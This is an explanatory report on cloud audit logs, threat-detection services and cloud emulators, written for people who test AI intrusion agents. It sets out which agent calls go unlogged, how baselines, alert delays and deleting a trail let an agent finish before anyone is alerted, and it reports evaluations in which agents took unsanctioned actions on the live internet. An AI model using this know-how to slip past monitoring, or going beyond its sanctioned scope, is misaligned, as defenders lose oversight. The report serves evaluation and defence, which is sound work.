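# Cloud Audit Logs and Threat Alerts in Tests of AI Intrusion Agents

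## What are cloud accounts, audit logs, alerts and mock clouds?

A cloud audit log is a cloud provider's record of the requests that people and programs make in a customer's account. It shows who made each request, when, from where and with what result. Detection services read these logs, along with other signals, and raise an alert when they find activity that looks like an intrusion. Security teams rely on both the logs and the alerts to notice break-ins. Both are also relevant to a newer kind of test, in which researchers have an AI agent try to break into a computer system and measure how far it gets. An AI agent is a model that pursues a goal by running commands and calling tools in a loop, with little or no human direction. Many of these tests run on a mock cloud, software that imitates a real cloud but usually can't detect the agent.

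### Accounts, principals and credentials

Customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, rent storage, databases and virtual machines inside an account. AWS describes the account as a container for those resources and as their basic security boundary. Anyone who holds credentials for the account can access the resources inside it. Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud divide their customers' resources in a similar way, under other names.

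Customers run all this through the control plane, the set of interfaces they use to create, read and change resources, identities and permissions. Each request to one of these interfaces is an API call, whether it comes from a click on a web page, a typed command or a script. Giving a role new permissions and setting up the audit log are both control-plane calls. AWS's *GuardDuty foundational data sources* lists both among the events that the company's detection service, GuardDuty, monitors.

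Each call is made by a principal, which is a user, a role or a service identity. According to AWS's *How IAM works*, Identity and Access Management (IAM), the AWS system for permissions, first matches the credentials to a principal that the account trusts. It then gathers the details of the request, such as the action, the resource, the IP address and the time, and checks them against the policies that apply. IAM denies requests by default. An explicit "allow" in a policy overrides the default, but an explicit "deny" in any policy overrides every "allow".

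A user normally represents one person or program and can have a password or a long-lived access key, while a role has neither. AWS's *IAM roles* explains that many different principals can take on the same role, provided that its trust policy names them. A principal does this by calling the AssumeRole operation, which, according to AWS's *AssumeRole*, returns temporary credentials consisting of an access key ID, a secret key and a security token. These credentials last at most twelve hours, or one hour if the caller used one role to reach another. While the principal works in the role, it has the role's permissions instead of its own.

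IAM checks credentials, not who is using them, so someone with a stolen key can make the same calls as its owner. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a security research group, notes that intruders can also connect through the same web console and command-line tools as everybody else. MITRE's *Valid Accounts*, an entry in the ATT&CK catalogue of intruder techniques, adds that some intruders deliberately avoid malware because legitimate access is harder to detect without it. Defenders therefore have to look for unusual behaviour. For cloud accounts, MITRE's *Valid Accounts: Cloud Accounts* (2020) suggests looking for API calls outside an identity's normal scope, such as changes to permissions or the use of a service it has never used before.

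### One refused request, in five stages

Suppose an agent has found an access key for a user named build-bot, which a company uses to compile its software. The agent tries to assume a role named payroll-admin in the same account.

In the first stage, the call, IAM accepts build-bot's key as valid but refuses the request because no policy lets build-bot take the role. The agent gets an error that build-bot is not authorized to perform AssumeRole on that role. The same error often has an ordinary cause. For example, *Troubleshoot AWS CloudTrail errors*, a help page from Expel, which monitors its customers' clouds, shows the error for cases where Expel's own user lacks a permission it needs.

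CloudTrail, the AWS audit log, records the request in an entry with the principal, time, operation, source IP address, client software and requested role. If AWS refuses the request, the entry includes the error code AccessDenied. AWS shows this code in the annotated record of an intruder who had stolen a web server's temporary credentials and tried to create a user named "adm1n". According to AWS, CloudTrail logs all authenticated requests to IAM and to the token service behind AssumeRole, but when a caller in one account requests a role in another and AWS refuses, the target account's log has no entry. If payroll-admin belonged to a different company, that company would have no CloudTrail record of the attempt. After a successful request, CloudTrail logs later calls under the role's identity rather than the user's, so a defender has to go back to the AssumeRole entry to find build-bot.

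At the third stage, a detection service checks the entry. Some detectors count events. Haag (2021), in *AWS IAM AccessDenied Discovery Events*, published a rule for the log-analysis product Splunk that looks for an excessive number of refusals within an hour, on the theory that a thief exploring with a stolen key will be refused repeatedly. The rule covers only refusals to users, so it would have ignored the attempt to create "adm1n", which came from a role. Other detectors compare activity with a baseline, a learned picture of what is normal. Palo Alto Networks' *Multiple failed AWS assume role attempts* describes one that trains for 30 days and looks for an unusually high number of failed AssumeRole calls by one identity. A single refusal is unlikely to trigger either detector, so the agent's one attempt most likely goes no further than a log entry that nobody reads.

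If the agent then tries forty roles in ten minutes, it may well reach the fourth stage, the alert. An alert is one report by a detection service (AWS and Google call it a finding). Alerts differ in severity. Palo Alto Networks rates the ordinary version of this one "informational" and a more suspicious variation "medium", and a busy team may never open an informational alert. Whether the agent "got caught" therefore depends on which alerts count. Undetected success here means reaching the goal before any alert that a defender would act on, even if other alerts came earlier.

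The last stage is the defender's response. Palo Alto Networks advises the analyst to ask whether the owner of the identity knows about the attempts, to check the IP address and client software, and to look for role requests that succeeded at around the same time. If these checks point to an intrusion, the team contains it. The AWS checklist for the stolen web-server credentials includes closing the hole they leaked through, searching the logs of every region for other activity in the same session, and looking for new users or keys that would let the intruder back in. The analyst may instead find that a badly configured integration caused the alert, and close it.

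| Stage | In the example | Terms that belong here |
|---|---|---|
| Call | The agent asks for payroll-admin and IAM refuses | Control plane, principal, API call |
| Log record | CloudTrail stores an AccessDenied entry | Audit log |
| Judgement | A service compares the refusals with a threshold or with past activity | Detection service, baseline |
| Alert | The service reports an unusual number of failed attempts | Alert, finding |
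| Response | An analyst investigates, then contains the intrusion or closes the alert | Undetected success, if the agent reaches its goal before an alert that would lead to this stage |

Defender telemetry means audit logs, network and host signals, and the alerts that services derive from them. An emulator, or mock cloud, is software that answers a provider's API calls locally, without a real account. Emulators vary in how much of the real cloud they imitate beyond those calls.

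### Stealth, evasion and noise

Stealth is the extent to which an agent's activity goes unflagged, whether or not the agent tries to hide. For example, if build-bot lists the same storage buckets every night, an agent that lists them once more with build-bot's key will probably trigger no alert and so be stealthy without trying.

Evasion is any action an agent takes to avoid an alert. In one case described by AWS, an intruder copied and then deleted a customer's files in a session labelled "dev-migration-script", a name chosen to make it look like a routine developer task. Investigators compared the label with the source address and the deployment history, found that nobody had authorised such a migration, and treated the name as evidence of an intrusion. An agent that uses evasion can therefore still score badly on stealth.

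Noise is activity that is likely to raise an alert and isn't needed to reach the goal. An agent that already has the role it needs but tries 39 others is noisy. *StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026), a benchmark of how discreetly agents work, counts redundant requests as noise, along with broad reconnaissance where a targeted check would have been enough.

MITRE ATT&CK uses the term "stealth" differently from this report. In version 19, MITRE split its old Defense Evasion category into Stealth and Defense Impairment (*Updates*, 2026). It defines Stealth as hiding by blending in with legitimate activity, while leaving security controls and monitoring intact. This definition describes what an intruder is trying to do, so it is closer to evasion than to stealth as a measured result.

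### What an intrusion test scores

In an AI intrusion test, researchers give an agent a target, a goal and some tools, usually with a cap on money or tokens, and check how far it gets. The simplest goal is to get a flag, a secret string the agent should be able to read only after breaking in. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) tested six models on 240 challenges from four benchmarks, and counted an attempt as failed once its model fees reached $3.

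Longer tests use a cyber range, a network that researchers build for practising or measuring attacks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has one called The Last Ones, which simulates a corporate network, not a cloud. A full takeover involves 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole range. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

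Tests of intrusion agents usually measure success and partial progress. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026), a study of penetration-testing agents, adds efficiency. None of these scores falls when the agent acts conspicuously. AISI acknowledged that its ranges had no active defenders or defensive tooling and did not penalize the model for actions that would set off alerts. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. *PentestJudge* (2025) contrasts benchmarks that check only the end state with the work of professional penetration testers, who have to weigh their goal against staying unnoticed and keeping systems stable.

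### Emulators or real accounts

Software developers also have reasons unrelated to intruders for imitating cloud services. In *MockMaster*, Asif, Puerto and colleagues (2026) note that some components are hard to deploy, belong to other teams, or have side effects that disrupt tests. They also warn that hand-written mocks typically cover only a small fraction of the possible behaviours.

*An EMUSIM Technique and its Components in Cloud Computing* (2014) argued that simulation lets developers test under controlled, repeatable conditions without paying a provider. More recently, *A Consolidated Deployment Edition of a Microservice Core-Banking Platform* (2026) used moto, an emulator of AWS, to compare two editions of a banking system. Each edition went through ten rounds with fresh deployments, in randomised order. The paper does not present its figures as measurements of AWS, partly because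 moto models neither the delays of the real services nor their throttling (the limits that a provider puts on the rate of requests). Without throttling, an agent in an intrusion test can make hundreds of calls at a rate that a real provider might limit.

Mock clouds also make parallel runs easier. Dawson and Wood put eight models through 14 scenarios five times each, for a total of 560 runs. Their targets were small web applications in local containers, not cloud emulators, but the same number of runs in a real cloud would need 560 clean accounts or extensive cleanup between runs.

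Containment has become a more pressing reason to use an emulator. Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, quotes AISI's account of a cyber evaluation that went wrong between 25 and 28 July 2026. In 122 attempts at two challenges, AISI found 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet. The agents' attempts against real people and organisations failed, and AISI knew of no real-world harm, but it had to notify GitHub and work with it to remove what an agent had left behind. An emulator alone does not prevent such actions, because the machine running it may still have internet access. If testers cut off that access, the emulator still gives the agent a cloud to attack.

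The main reason to use a real account, despite the extra trouble, is that the provider's own logging and detection run there. AISI ran agents in a staging copy of its own AWS research platform, with the same detection systems as the live version, to see first-hand what a capable model could do in a defended cloud. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports that one basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, while a more advanced one flagged, among other things, repeated attempts to assume credentials. An emulator that only answers API calls could not have shown that difference. The whole project used less than £1,000 in model tokens. That figure excludes staff time and the cloud bill, but it suggests that cost is a weaker objection to real accounts than it may once have been.

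Testers can also limit the risk while still using real logs. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) tested an automated investigator of intrusions using a dedicated AWS account with no production workload, and gave the investigator real CloudTrail events from a decoy storage bucket.

Many tests still stop at the first of the five stages. There, an agent that tries forty roles can get the same score as one that tries only the right role. If nothing in a test can catch the agent, the test is of little use for estimating how likely a real defender would be to catch it.

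## How do AWS, Microsoft and Google turn account activity into alerts?

AWS, Microsoft and Google log administrative changes free of charge from the day a customer opens an account, but they differ on whether they also log reads. Most of their threat detection starts only when the customer turns on another service, which usually costs extra. Whether a provider flags an agent therefore depends on the account's settings as well as what the agent does.

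### What CloudTrail writes down

According to AWS's *How CloudTrail works*, every account has an event history, an unalterable record of the past 90 days of management events. Each region (a geographical group of data centres) has its own history. To keep events longer, customers create a trail, which delivers log files to a storage bucket. CloudTrail delivers one copy of management events free, but customers pay for storage.

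Management events, which AWS also calls control plane operations, include actions such as creating a bucket. Data events are operations on or inside a resource, such as reading a file in a bucket or running a function in Lambda, the AWS service for running short programs. According to the AWS CloudTrail FAQ, data events often come in high volumes, trails leave them out by default, and logging them costs extra. With default settings, the log therefore shows who changed a bucket's permissions but not who read the files in it.

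AWS's documentation is inconsistent about whether CloudTrail's event history includes read-only calls, which matter for detecting reconnaissance. According to the FAQ, the history covers only calls that create, modify or delete something, and customers who want read-only activity need to set up a trail. *How CloudTrail works* describes the history as a record of management events and mentions no such limit. Testers who want evidence of what an agent looked at can avoid relying on the event history by setting up a trail before they start.

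Each event is a record with named fields. In a sample from AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events*, a user called Mary_Major starts logging on a trail. The userIdentity field gives her user name, account and access key ID, and shows that her session had no multi-factor authentication. The eventSource field names the service that received the request, eventName gives the operation (StartLogging), and awsRegion and eventTime give the AWS region and time. The sourceIPAddress field gives the caller's IP address, and userAgent identifies the client, here version 2.13.5 of the AWS command-line tool. If a caller uses temporary credentials, userIdentity also shows how the caller obtained them, according to AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element*.

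AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events* describes the requestParameters field, which lists what the caller asked for, and the responseElements field, which lists what the service returned. CloudTrail fills in responseElements only for operations that make changes, so the record of a read can show which password somebody fetched, but not the password itself. If the request fails, errorCode and errorMessage give the reason. When a principal in one account uses an encryption key that belongs to another account, CloudTrail sends a record to each account and gives both records the same sharedEventID.

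Fields about the session can help investigators work out how an intruder operated. In one worked investigation, AWS examines a record of an intruder launching virtual machines to mine cryptocurrency. The session was only 50 seconds old and had no multi-factor authentication. It had started in the web console, but the userAgent field showed that the command came from CloudShell, a command line that runs in the browser. AWS's investigators concluded that the intruder had arrived with a prepared script. An AI agent working quickly could leave similar timestamps, and the record alone would not show whether a script or a model had chosen the calls.

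### What GuardDuty reads

GuardDuty is off by default, and customers have to turn it on separately in each region. AWS's *Amazon GuardDuty FAQs* describes a 30-day free trial, after which the price depends mainly on how much data GuardDuty analyses.

GuardDuty always reads CloudTrail management events, flow logs, which describe the network traffic of virtual machines, and DNS query logs, which show the domain names those machines look up. It can read the DNS queries only if the machines use AWS's own resolver, as they do by default. GuardDuty takes its own copy of all this data, so a customer doesn't need to set up a trail or flow logs, and changing a trail doesn't affect what GuardDuty receives.

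GuardDuty discards the logs after analysing them and keeps its findings for 90 days. A tester who wants to know which calls it failed to flag needs a separate record of the calls, such as a trail.

Customers can add protection plans that cover more sources. S3 Protection covers operations on individual files in storage buckets. EKS Protection covers the audit logs of Kubernetes clusters, which manage groups of containers. Runtime Monitoring uses software inside a machine or container to watch its processes, files and network connections. AI Protection, which AWS added in July 2026, looks for unusual or malicious calls to AWS's services for running AI models.

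Two accounts with GuardDuty can have different protection plans without anyone deliberately choosing this. A customer who turns GuardDuty on through the console or the API also gets S3 Protection and EKS Protection by default. When an organisation enrols an account automatically, the account gets these two plans only if the administrator has included them. A test report that mentions only "GuardDuty enabled" therefore omits whether GuardDuty was monitoring the agent's file reads in S3.

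According to its *Document history for Amazon GuardDuty*, AWS also added attack-sequence findings to the service in December 2024 and, in March 2026, a finding for access keys it believes to be compromised. An agent that went undetected in early 2024 might be detected if it made the same calls today.

### Azure's activity log, Entra's sign-in logs and the Defender plans

Microsoft splits the record of account activity between two products. The Azure activity log covers the control plane of a subscription, which is Azure's closest equivalent to an AWS account. Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, keeps separate logs of sign-ins and of changes to users and groups. The details below follow Microsoft's documentation as of 2025.

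Azure's activity log records operations that create, change or delete resources, along with who requested them. It doesn't record reads. Azure keeps the entries for 90 days at no charge, and customers can't edit or delete them. Operations inside a resource, such as reading a stored file, are recorded in resource logs, which Azure collects only after the customer creates a diagnostic setting and chooses where to send them.

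Entra's sign-in logs record which identity obtained access, from what address, and to which application. They list people separately from service principals, the identities that programs use. Entra keeps the logs for 7 days under a free licence and 30 days under a paid one. An investigator usually needs the activity log as well, because it records what an identity changed after signing in.

The free part of Defender for Cloud checks a customer's configuration and recommends improvements. Threat alerts come from paid plans, each covering one type of resource, such as servers, storage, databases or containers. Defender for Resource Manager, the plan most like GuardDuty's analysis of CloudTrail, monitors control-plane operations. Alerts about suspicious sign-ins come from a separate product, Entra ID Protection. A company can therefore pay for the servers plan and still have no monitoring for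 permission changes made by an intruder.

### Google's audit logs and Security Command Center

Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* describes four types of log. Admin Activity logs record changes to how resources are configured, such as a new virtual machine or a change of permissions. System Event logs record changes that Google's own systems make, such as adding machines to meet demand. Google always writes both types, and customers can't turn them off. Policy Denied logs record when a service refuses access because of a security policy. Google writes these by default too, but it charges for storing them, and customers can filter them out.

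Data Access logs record both operations on customers' data and reads of configuration. They are off by default, except for the data warehouse BigQuery, because they can be very large. Google Cloud's *Best practices for Cloud Audit Logs* recommends turning them on where possible, but suggests that customers can probably leave them out of development projects to save money. A researcher who tests an agent in a typical development project could therefore get a much less complete record than a production project would provide.

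The logs don't always identify the caller. When Google refuses a read for lack of permission, it may remove the caller's email address from the entry, unless the caller is a service account. It never does this for successful access or for any write. Resources open to the public produce no audit logs, which Google says protects the identities of end users.

Google Cloud describes the Standard tier of Security Command Center, its detection service, as basic management of security and compliance, and lists threat detection only from the Premium tier upwards. Standard is free, while Premium and Enterprise each have their own pricing, according to Google Cloud's *Security Command Center service tiers*. Packt's *Threat detection*, a book for security engineers, names four detectors in Premium: Event Threat Detection, Container Threat Detection, VM Threat Detection and Anomaly Detection.

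Google's Event Threat Detection compares logs with threat intelligence. According to an evaluation guide from Google Cloud, customers should enable the network flow, DNS and firewall logs that it needs. AWS's GuardDuty takes its own copy of flow and DNS data whether or not the customer logs them. The Enterprise tier of Google's Security Command Center extends detection to AWS and Azure. According to Google Cloud's *Google SecOps features in Security Command Center Enterprise*, this tier includes ready-made detection rules for all three clouds and lets customers write a limited number of their own.

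| | AWS | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to resources and permissions | CloudTrail management events, on by default | Azure activity log, on by default | Admin Activity logs, always on |
| Reads of configuration | CloudTrail management events, though AWS's pages differ on whether the default history shows them | Absent from the activity log | Data Access logs, off by default except for BigQuery |
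| Reads of stored data | CloudTrail data events, off by default and charged | Resource logs, off until the customer creates a diagnostic setting | Data Access logs, off by default except for BigQuery |
| Detection service | GuardDuty | Defender for Cloud, with Entra ID Protection for sign-ins | Security Command Center |
| What the customer needs for threat alerts | GuardDuty turned on in each region, plus optional protection plans | A paid plan for each type of resource | The Premium or Enterprise tier |

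For tests of AI agents, the most important difference in the table is how each cloud logs reads of configuration. An agent with a stolen key usually has to find out first what the key can reach. In AWS, the calls it makes to do this are management events, so a trail captures them and GuardDuty receives them. With default settings in Azure or Google Cloud, the same exploration may leave no entry in the audit log. A result about how much an agent reveals during reconnaissance in one cloud may therefore not hold in another.

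### Four ways an alert arises

The simplest detector is a fixed rule, which raises an alert whenever a certain event occurs, whoever caused it. AWS's *GuardDuty IAM finding types* lists Stealth:IAMUser/CloudTrailLoggingDisabled, which is triggered when somebody deletes or updates a trail, or deletes the bucket that holds its logs. A rule like this works from the first day because it needs no record of past behaviour, but it can't distinguish an intruder from an administrator doing routine cleanup. That may be why AWS rates this finding "low" by default.

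Some fixed rules respond to the tester's equipment. GuardDuty, for example, has a medium-severity finding for API calls from a machine that runs Kali Linux, an operating system popular with penetration testers. If researchers give their agent a Kali machine, GuardDuty may flag its first call however careful the agent is, so that alert would not be evidence about the agent's stealth.

Alerts can also come from threat intelligence, such as lists of addresses and domains that attackers are known to use. AWS raises the finding Recon:IAMUser/MaliciousIPCaller when a call to list or describe resources comes from an address on such a list. AWS compiles some of the intelligence itself and gets the rest from companies such as Proofpoint and CrowdStrike, and customers can add their own lists. The finding for compromised keys is similar, but it relies on AWS's intelligence about the key instead of the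 address. Its default severity is "high", while MaliciousIPCaller's is "medium".

Matches of this kind are strong evidence in a real intrusion but are a poor measure of an agent's skill. A research group that runs its agent from an ordinary office address will probably never trigger MaliciousIPCaller, while a criminal using the same agent from a server with a bad reputation might trigger it on the first call.

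Alerts based on departures from a baseline depend much more on behaviour. GuardDuty's Discovery:IAMUser/AnomalousBehavior finding covers API calls that intruders commonly use to explore, such as listing access keys or describing virtual machines. A machine-learning model evaluates every API request in the account based on who made it, from where, and which operation it was. A finding may cover one unusual call or several related calls that one identity made close together.

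GuardDuty has similar AnomalousBehavior findings for other stages of an attack, and their default severity rises with the potential harm. Discovery is rated low. Gaining extra permissions, stealing credentials and setting up lasting access are rated medium, while collecting data and tampering with it are rated high. If a team looks only at alerts rated medium or higher, an agent can explore clumsily and still go unnoticed until it tries to use what it has found.

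Correlation joins several steps into one alert. A single call to list users is rarely worth an analyst's time, but the same call followed by new permissions and a copied database may well be. AWS calls such ambiguous events "weak signals". Its GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection service looks for suspicious sequences within a rolling 24-hour window and combines weak signals with existing GuardDuty findings. The service is included with GuardDuty at no extra cost.

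According to AWS's *GuardDuty attack sequence finding types*, the AttackSequence:IAM/CompromisedCredentials finding reports a series of suspicious actions made with the same credentials and has a default severity of "critical". AWS calls its correlation algorithms proprietary and names only some of the factors they use, including the reputation of the IP address and the order of the API calls. Researchers can therefore see which sequences raise the alert, but they can't calculate how close an agent came to raising it.

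The customer's settings also affect correlation. Without S3 Protection, GuardDuty can detect that a bucket's permissions have been made too permissive, but it can't connect this change to the theft of files that follows. It also excludes archived findings, including those archived automatically by a customer's suppression rules, so a team that suppresses a noisy alert may remove a step that would have completed a sequence.

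Microsoft's products use the same four methods. For example, Defender for Resource Manager uses threat intelligence for its alert "Azure Resource Manager operation from suspicious IP address". Defender for Cloud groups related alerts into security incidents.

### Learning periods and delays

A baseline takes time to build. GuardDuty does not use activity from before the customer turned it on, so in a new test account its model has little to compare an agent's activity with. AWS publishes learning periods for only some of its detectors. In *GuardDuty RDS Protection*, which covers database logins, AWS warns that a new database may produce no anomaly findings for up to two weeks. AWS gives no learning period in its descriptions of the AnomalousBehavior findings for API calls.

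CloudTrail has its own optional anomaly detector, called Insights, which learns the normal rate of calls and errors in an account and reports departures from it. It might pick up a burst like the forty failed attempts to assume a role within ten minutes in the earlier example. Insights is off by default and costs extra. After a customer turns it on, the first results may take up to 36 hours for a trail and up to seven days for an event data store, a database of events that customers can query.

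According to Microsoft's 2025 documentation, Entra ID Protection needed a learning period for each user before it could raise some alerts. For atypical travel, the period was 14 days or 10 logins, whichever came first. The alert for unfamiliar sign-in properties stayed off for at least five days for a new user.

Baselines also change over time. If the same computer outside AWS regularly uses credentials that belong to a virtual machine, GuardDuty starts to treat this as expected and stops reporting it. This spares companies with unusual networks many false alarms. But in a long series of test runs from one computer, it could make later runs look stealthier than earlier ones even if the agent's behaviour never changed.

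Logs and alerts take time to arrive. CloudTrail typically delivers an event within five minutes of the call, but it can take longer, and late events include a field that gives the reason for the delay. AWS's *CloudTrail concepts* states that events in a log file appear in no particular order. CloudTrail may also deliver the same event twice. Anyone reconstructing an agent's path therefore has to sort the records by time and remove duplicates, which share an eventID.

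GuardDuty sends new findings in near real time, according to AWS's *Processing GuardDuty findings with Amazon EventBridge*, and sends notifications of new finding types within five minutes, according to an AWS support page. It groups further occurrences of the same finding into one notification every six hours by default, though an administrator can shorten the interval to one hour or 15 minutes.

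AWS's *GuardDuty finding aggregation* explains that GuardDuty updates an existing finding when it detects more activity related to the same issue. In its example, many attempts to guess a server's password become one finding with a rising count. An agent that made three attempts and one that made three thousand could therefore each produce a single finding. A tester who measured noise by counting findings would give both agents the same score, but the count inside each finding would show the difference.

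### Ten calls by a stolen identity

Suppose an agent has again stolen build-bot's key and is trying to get a payroll file. The company turned on GuardDuty through the console months ago, so it has S3 Protection. It also has one trail with default settings. Build-bot normally only uploads finished programs to one bucket every night, but an administrator has mistakenly left it able to change its own permissions.

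| Call | Purpose | In the trail by default? | Alert that GuardDuty might raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. ListAccessKeys | See which keys a user has | Yes | Discovery:IAMUser/AnomalousBehavior (low) |
| 2. DescribeInstances | List the virtual machines | Yes | Same finding as call 1 |
| 3. GetRolePolicy | Read what payroll-admin may do | Yes | Same finding as call 1 |
| 4. AssumeRole | Try to become payroll-admin, which IAM refuses | Yes, with an error code | Probably none for this call alone |
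| 5. PutUserPolicy | Give build-bot wider permissions | Yes | PrivilegeEscalation:IAMUser/AnomalousBehavior (medium) |
| 6. CreateAccessKey | Make a second key for later use | Yes | Persistence:IAMUser/AnomalousBehavior (medium) |
| 7. GetSecretValue | Fetch a stored password | Yes, without the password | CredentialAccess:IAMUser/AnomalousBehavior (medium) |
| 8. GetObject | Read the payroll file | No, only if the company pays for data events | An S3 Protection finding for unusual access to a bucket |
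| 9. Invoke | Run one of the company's Lambda functions | No, only if the company pays for data events | Probably none for the call itself |
| 10. DeleteTrail | Delete the trail | Yes | Stealth:IAMUser/CloudTrailLoggingDisabled (low) |

Eight of the ten calls are management events, which the trail records at no extra charge. Unless the company pays to log file-level events too, it would have a good record of how the agent prepared but no entry for call 8, the theft itself, in which the agent read the file. S3 Protection could still raise an alert, because GuardDuty can read file-level events directly even when the customer doesn't log them. Call 9 is harder to detect. GuardDuty's optional Lambda Protection examines functions' network traffic, so it might react to what the function does next, but not to the request that started it.

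Deleting the trail stops new log files from reaching the company's bucket, but the 90-day event history continues and GuardDuty still receives its own copy of the events. The deletion is the only one of the ten calls that matches a fixed rule, so it may raise an alert even in an account with no baseline.

None of these alerts is certain to fire. The first seven calls look strange because build-bot's routine is so narrow, but the same calls made with an administrator's key might match the baseline and raise no alert. If GuardDuty finds enough of the calls suspicious, it may combine them into AttackSequence:IAM/CompromisedCredentials, a finding rated "critical" that a busy team is much less likely to overlook than a handful of low and medium findings. If AWS already suspected the key was stolen, the first call could raise a "high" alert by itself.

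An agent could also outpace the alerts by making all ten calls in two minutes. Even if GuardDuty flagged the first, the notification could take up to five minutes, and an analyst would then need time to read it. By then the agent would already have the payroll file. The run would count as an undetected success, although GuardDuty might have flagged most of the agent's steps.

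## Which audit and detection functions do cloud emulators reproduce?

Several cloud emulators now record at least some of the calls they receive, and a few deliver the records much as the provider would. The common claim that audit logs and alerts exist only in real accounts is therefore out of date for logs, though it still holds for alerts. None of the emulators below has a documented detector that checks whether an agent's calls look like an intrusion.

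Emulators can imitate a security service at three levels: settings, records and detection. An emulator imitates the settings if it accepts the service's API calls, so that a script can create a trail or turn on GuardDuty and read the configuration back. It imitates the records if it writes audit entries for what people and programs do. To imitate detection, it would have to read those entries and raise the same alerts as the real service.

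A list of supported services doesn't show which audit and detection functions an emulator reproduces. Moto's *Implemented Services* lists CloudTrail, for example. But Moto's *cloudtrail* documents an early version that let users create a trail and start logging but didn't support LookupEvents, the operation that retrieves recorded events.

### Audit records in AWS emulators

LocalStack is a widely used emulator with free and paid plans. LocalStack's *CloudTrail* lists 17 of the service's 60 operations as implemented, available from the Ultimate plan. In its worked example, the user creates a bucket and a trail, starts logging and configures the trail to record file operations. The user then copies a file into the bucket and calls LookupEvents, which returns a PutObject event with the names of the bucket and the file. The write produced this event, so LocalStack imitates audit records as well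 as settings.

The 17 supported operations, out of 60, include everything needed to create a trail, choose its events, start it and look up the results. Most of the missing ones manage dashboards, imports, channels, queries and event data stores, so the emulation is more substantial than the count suggests. The page doesn't list which calls are logged, so testers who plan to rely on the log should make each call they care about once and check that an entry appears.

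Floci is another local emulator, and its *CloudTrail* is more specific about what it records. Floci logs six operations on S3 buckets and files, including failed attempts, and successful calls to two operations that change a stored secret. If the user turns on permission checks, it logs refused S3 requests with the code AccessDenied. Floci writes these records to compressed files in the same folder layout that AWS uses, so tools that read CloudTrail files from a bucket should find them.

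Of the ten calls that build-bot's thief made in the earlier example, a default trail in AWS misses only two, the reading of the payroll file and the running of a function. According to Floci's documentation, a Floci trail that covers the right bucket would record the reading of the payroll file and none of the other nine calls. An investigator would therefore have evidence of the theft but not of the preparation, because the agent could list keys, try to assume a role, widen its own permissions and create a second key without leaving an entry.

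Floci also delivers records faster than AWS, every 60 seconds by default instead of after about five minutes. It accepts a setting for sending events to CloudWatch Logs, the AWS service for storing and searching logs, but doesn't send them, so a detection rule that reads from there would receive nothing.

Smaller emulators keep simpler logs. CloudMock's *CloudTrail* describes its records as "internally recorded API calls, not comprehensive AWS event history". CloudMock holds these records in memory and never delivers them to a bucket. It also accepts settings for Insights, CloudTrail's anomaly detector, but generates no Insights events. MiniStack's *CloudTrail* lists 15 operations and an in-memory audit log.

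Noctaxris has one of the fuller logs, perhaps because its developers built it for security exercises. Kyaxris Labs' *Noctaxris* (2026) covers version 1.4.1, from August. Noctaxris records calls as they happen, with the user name, some details of the session and, for many calls, the resources involved. While a trail is on, Noctaxris delivers new entries to a bucket, along with a digest for checking the log files. It also evaluates permissions in some depth, including organisation-wide policies, so an agent that lacks permission for a call should get a refusal, as it would in AWS.

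Noctaxris can optionally add invented events to the log, which could help an instructor create a realistic history for an exercise. In a test of an agent, the invented entries would need a mark to distinguish them from those produced by the agent's actions.

### GuardDuty without detection

Floci's *GuardDuty* describes an emulator that stores the service's settings but does not detect threats: "No findings are generated." Users can create a detector, turn its features on and off, enrol other accounts and choose a bucket for exported findings. Floci returns these settings on request.

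Floci shows some stored settings as active although it does not act on them. A plan for scanning a bucket for malware has the status ACTIVE, and an export destination has the status PUBLISHING as soon as the user creates it, but Floci does no scanning or exporting. A script that checked only these fields would wrongly report that the account was being monitored.

These settings serve developers who use Terraform, a tool that builds cloud resources from configuration files. Terraform needs to create a detector and later read back the same settings, which does not require findings. Floci also copies the exact error message that Terraform expects when a detector is missing.

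The number of operations an emulator supports is a poor guide to whether it detects threats. A coverage report dated 13 May 2026 from the AWS emulator winterbaume lists 85 of GuardDuty's 87 operations as supported by winterbaume, 12 by Moto and none by Floci. Floci's documentation now lists 25, but Floci still produces no findings.

Customers use GuardDuty's API to configure the service, manage member accounts and read, filter or archive findings. AWS analyses their activity in the background, and none of the operations on winterbaume's list makes GuardDuty assess a set of API calls. An emulator could therefore support all 87 operations without being able to detect threats.

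A high count could even make a test easier to misread. If an emulator supports ListFindings but can't detect intrusions, the call will presumably return an empty list, which a scoring script may record as zero alerts. Floci doesn't implement ListFindings, so the same script should fail, and the tester can at least see that something is wrong.

Noctaxris's laboratory version of GuardDuty returns only findings that the user has submitted. After turning on an option, the user submits a finding through the InjectFindings operation, and ListFindings and GetFindings then return it. A companion feature, modelled on AWS's investigation service Detective, matches findings with CloudTrail entries that share a resource or source address.

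Inserted findings are useful for teaching people to investigate an alert, or for testing whether software can. An instructor could run an intrusion, insert a suitable finding and ask students to trace it back through the log. But Noctaxris reports a finding only if someone inserts it, so an agent can try forty roles in ten minutes without triggering one. Its documentation lists attack sequences among the features it doesn't implement, and it has no engine for CloudTrail Insights.

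Emulators of other AWS security services have similar gaps. MiniStack's version of Amazon Inspector, a service that looks for software vulnerabilities, returns placeholder findings without scanning anything. MiniStack also stores rules for AWS's web firewall but doesn't enforce them.

### Azure and Google Cloud

LocalStack's emulator for Azure keeps a more complete control-plane log than Floci does for AWS. According to LocalStack's *Monitor*, the emulator records every write, deletion and action on a resource, with the caller, the outcome and an identifier that links the events of one operation. The sample output includes entries for "List Storage Account Keys", which are useful because an intruder with those keys can access the stored data.

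LocalStack also produces many of Azure's resource logs if the user creates a diagnostic setting, which Azure also requires. These include reads, writes and deletions in storage, and audit events from key vaults and Kubernetes clusters. LocalStack's *Log Analytics* explains how to search the logs with KQL, Azure's query language. A defender could therefore practise a realistic search for an agent's activity without an Azure subscription.

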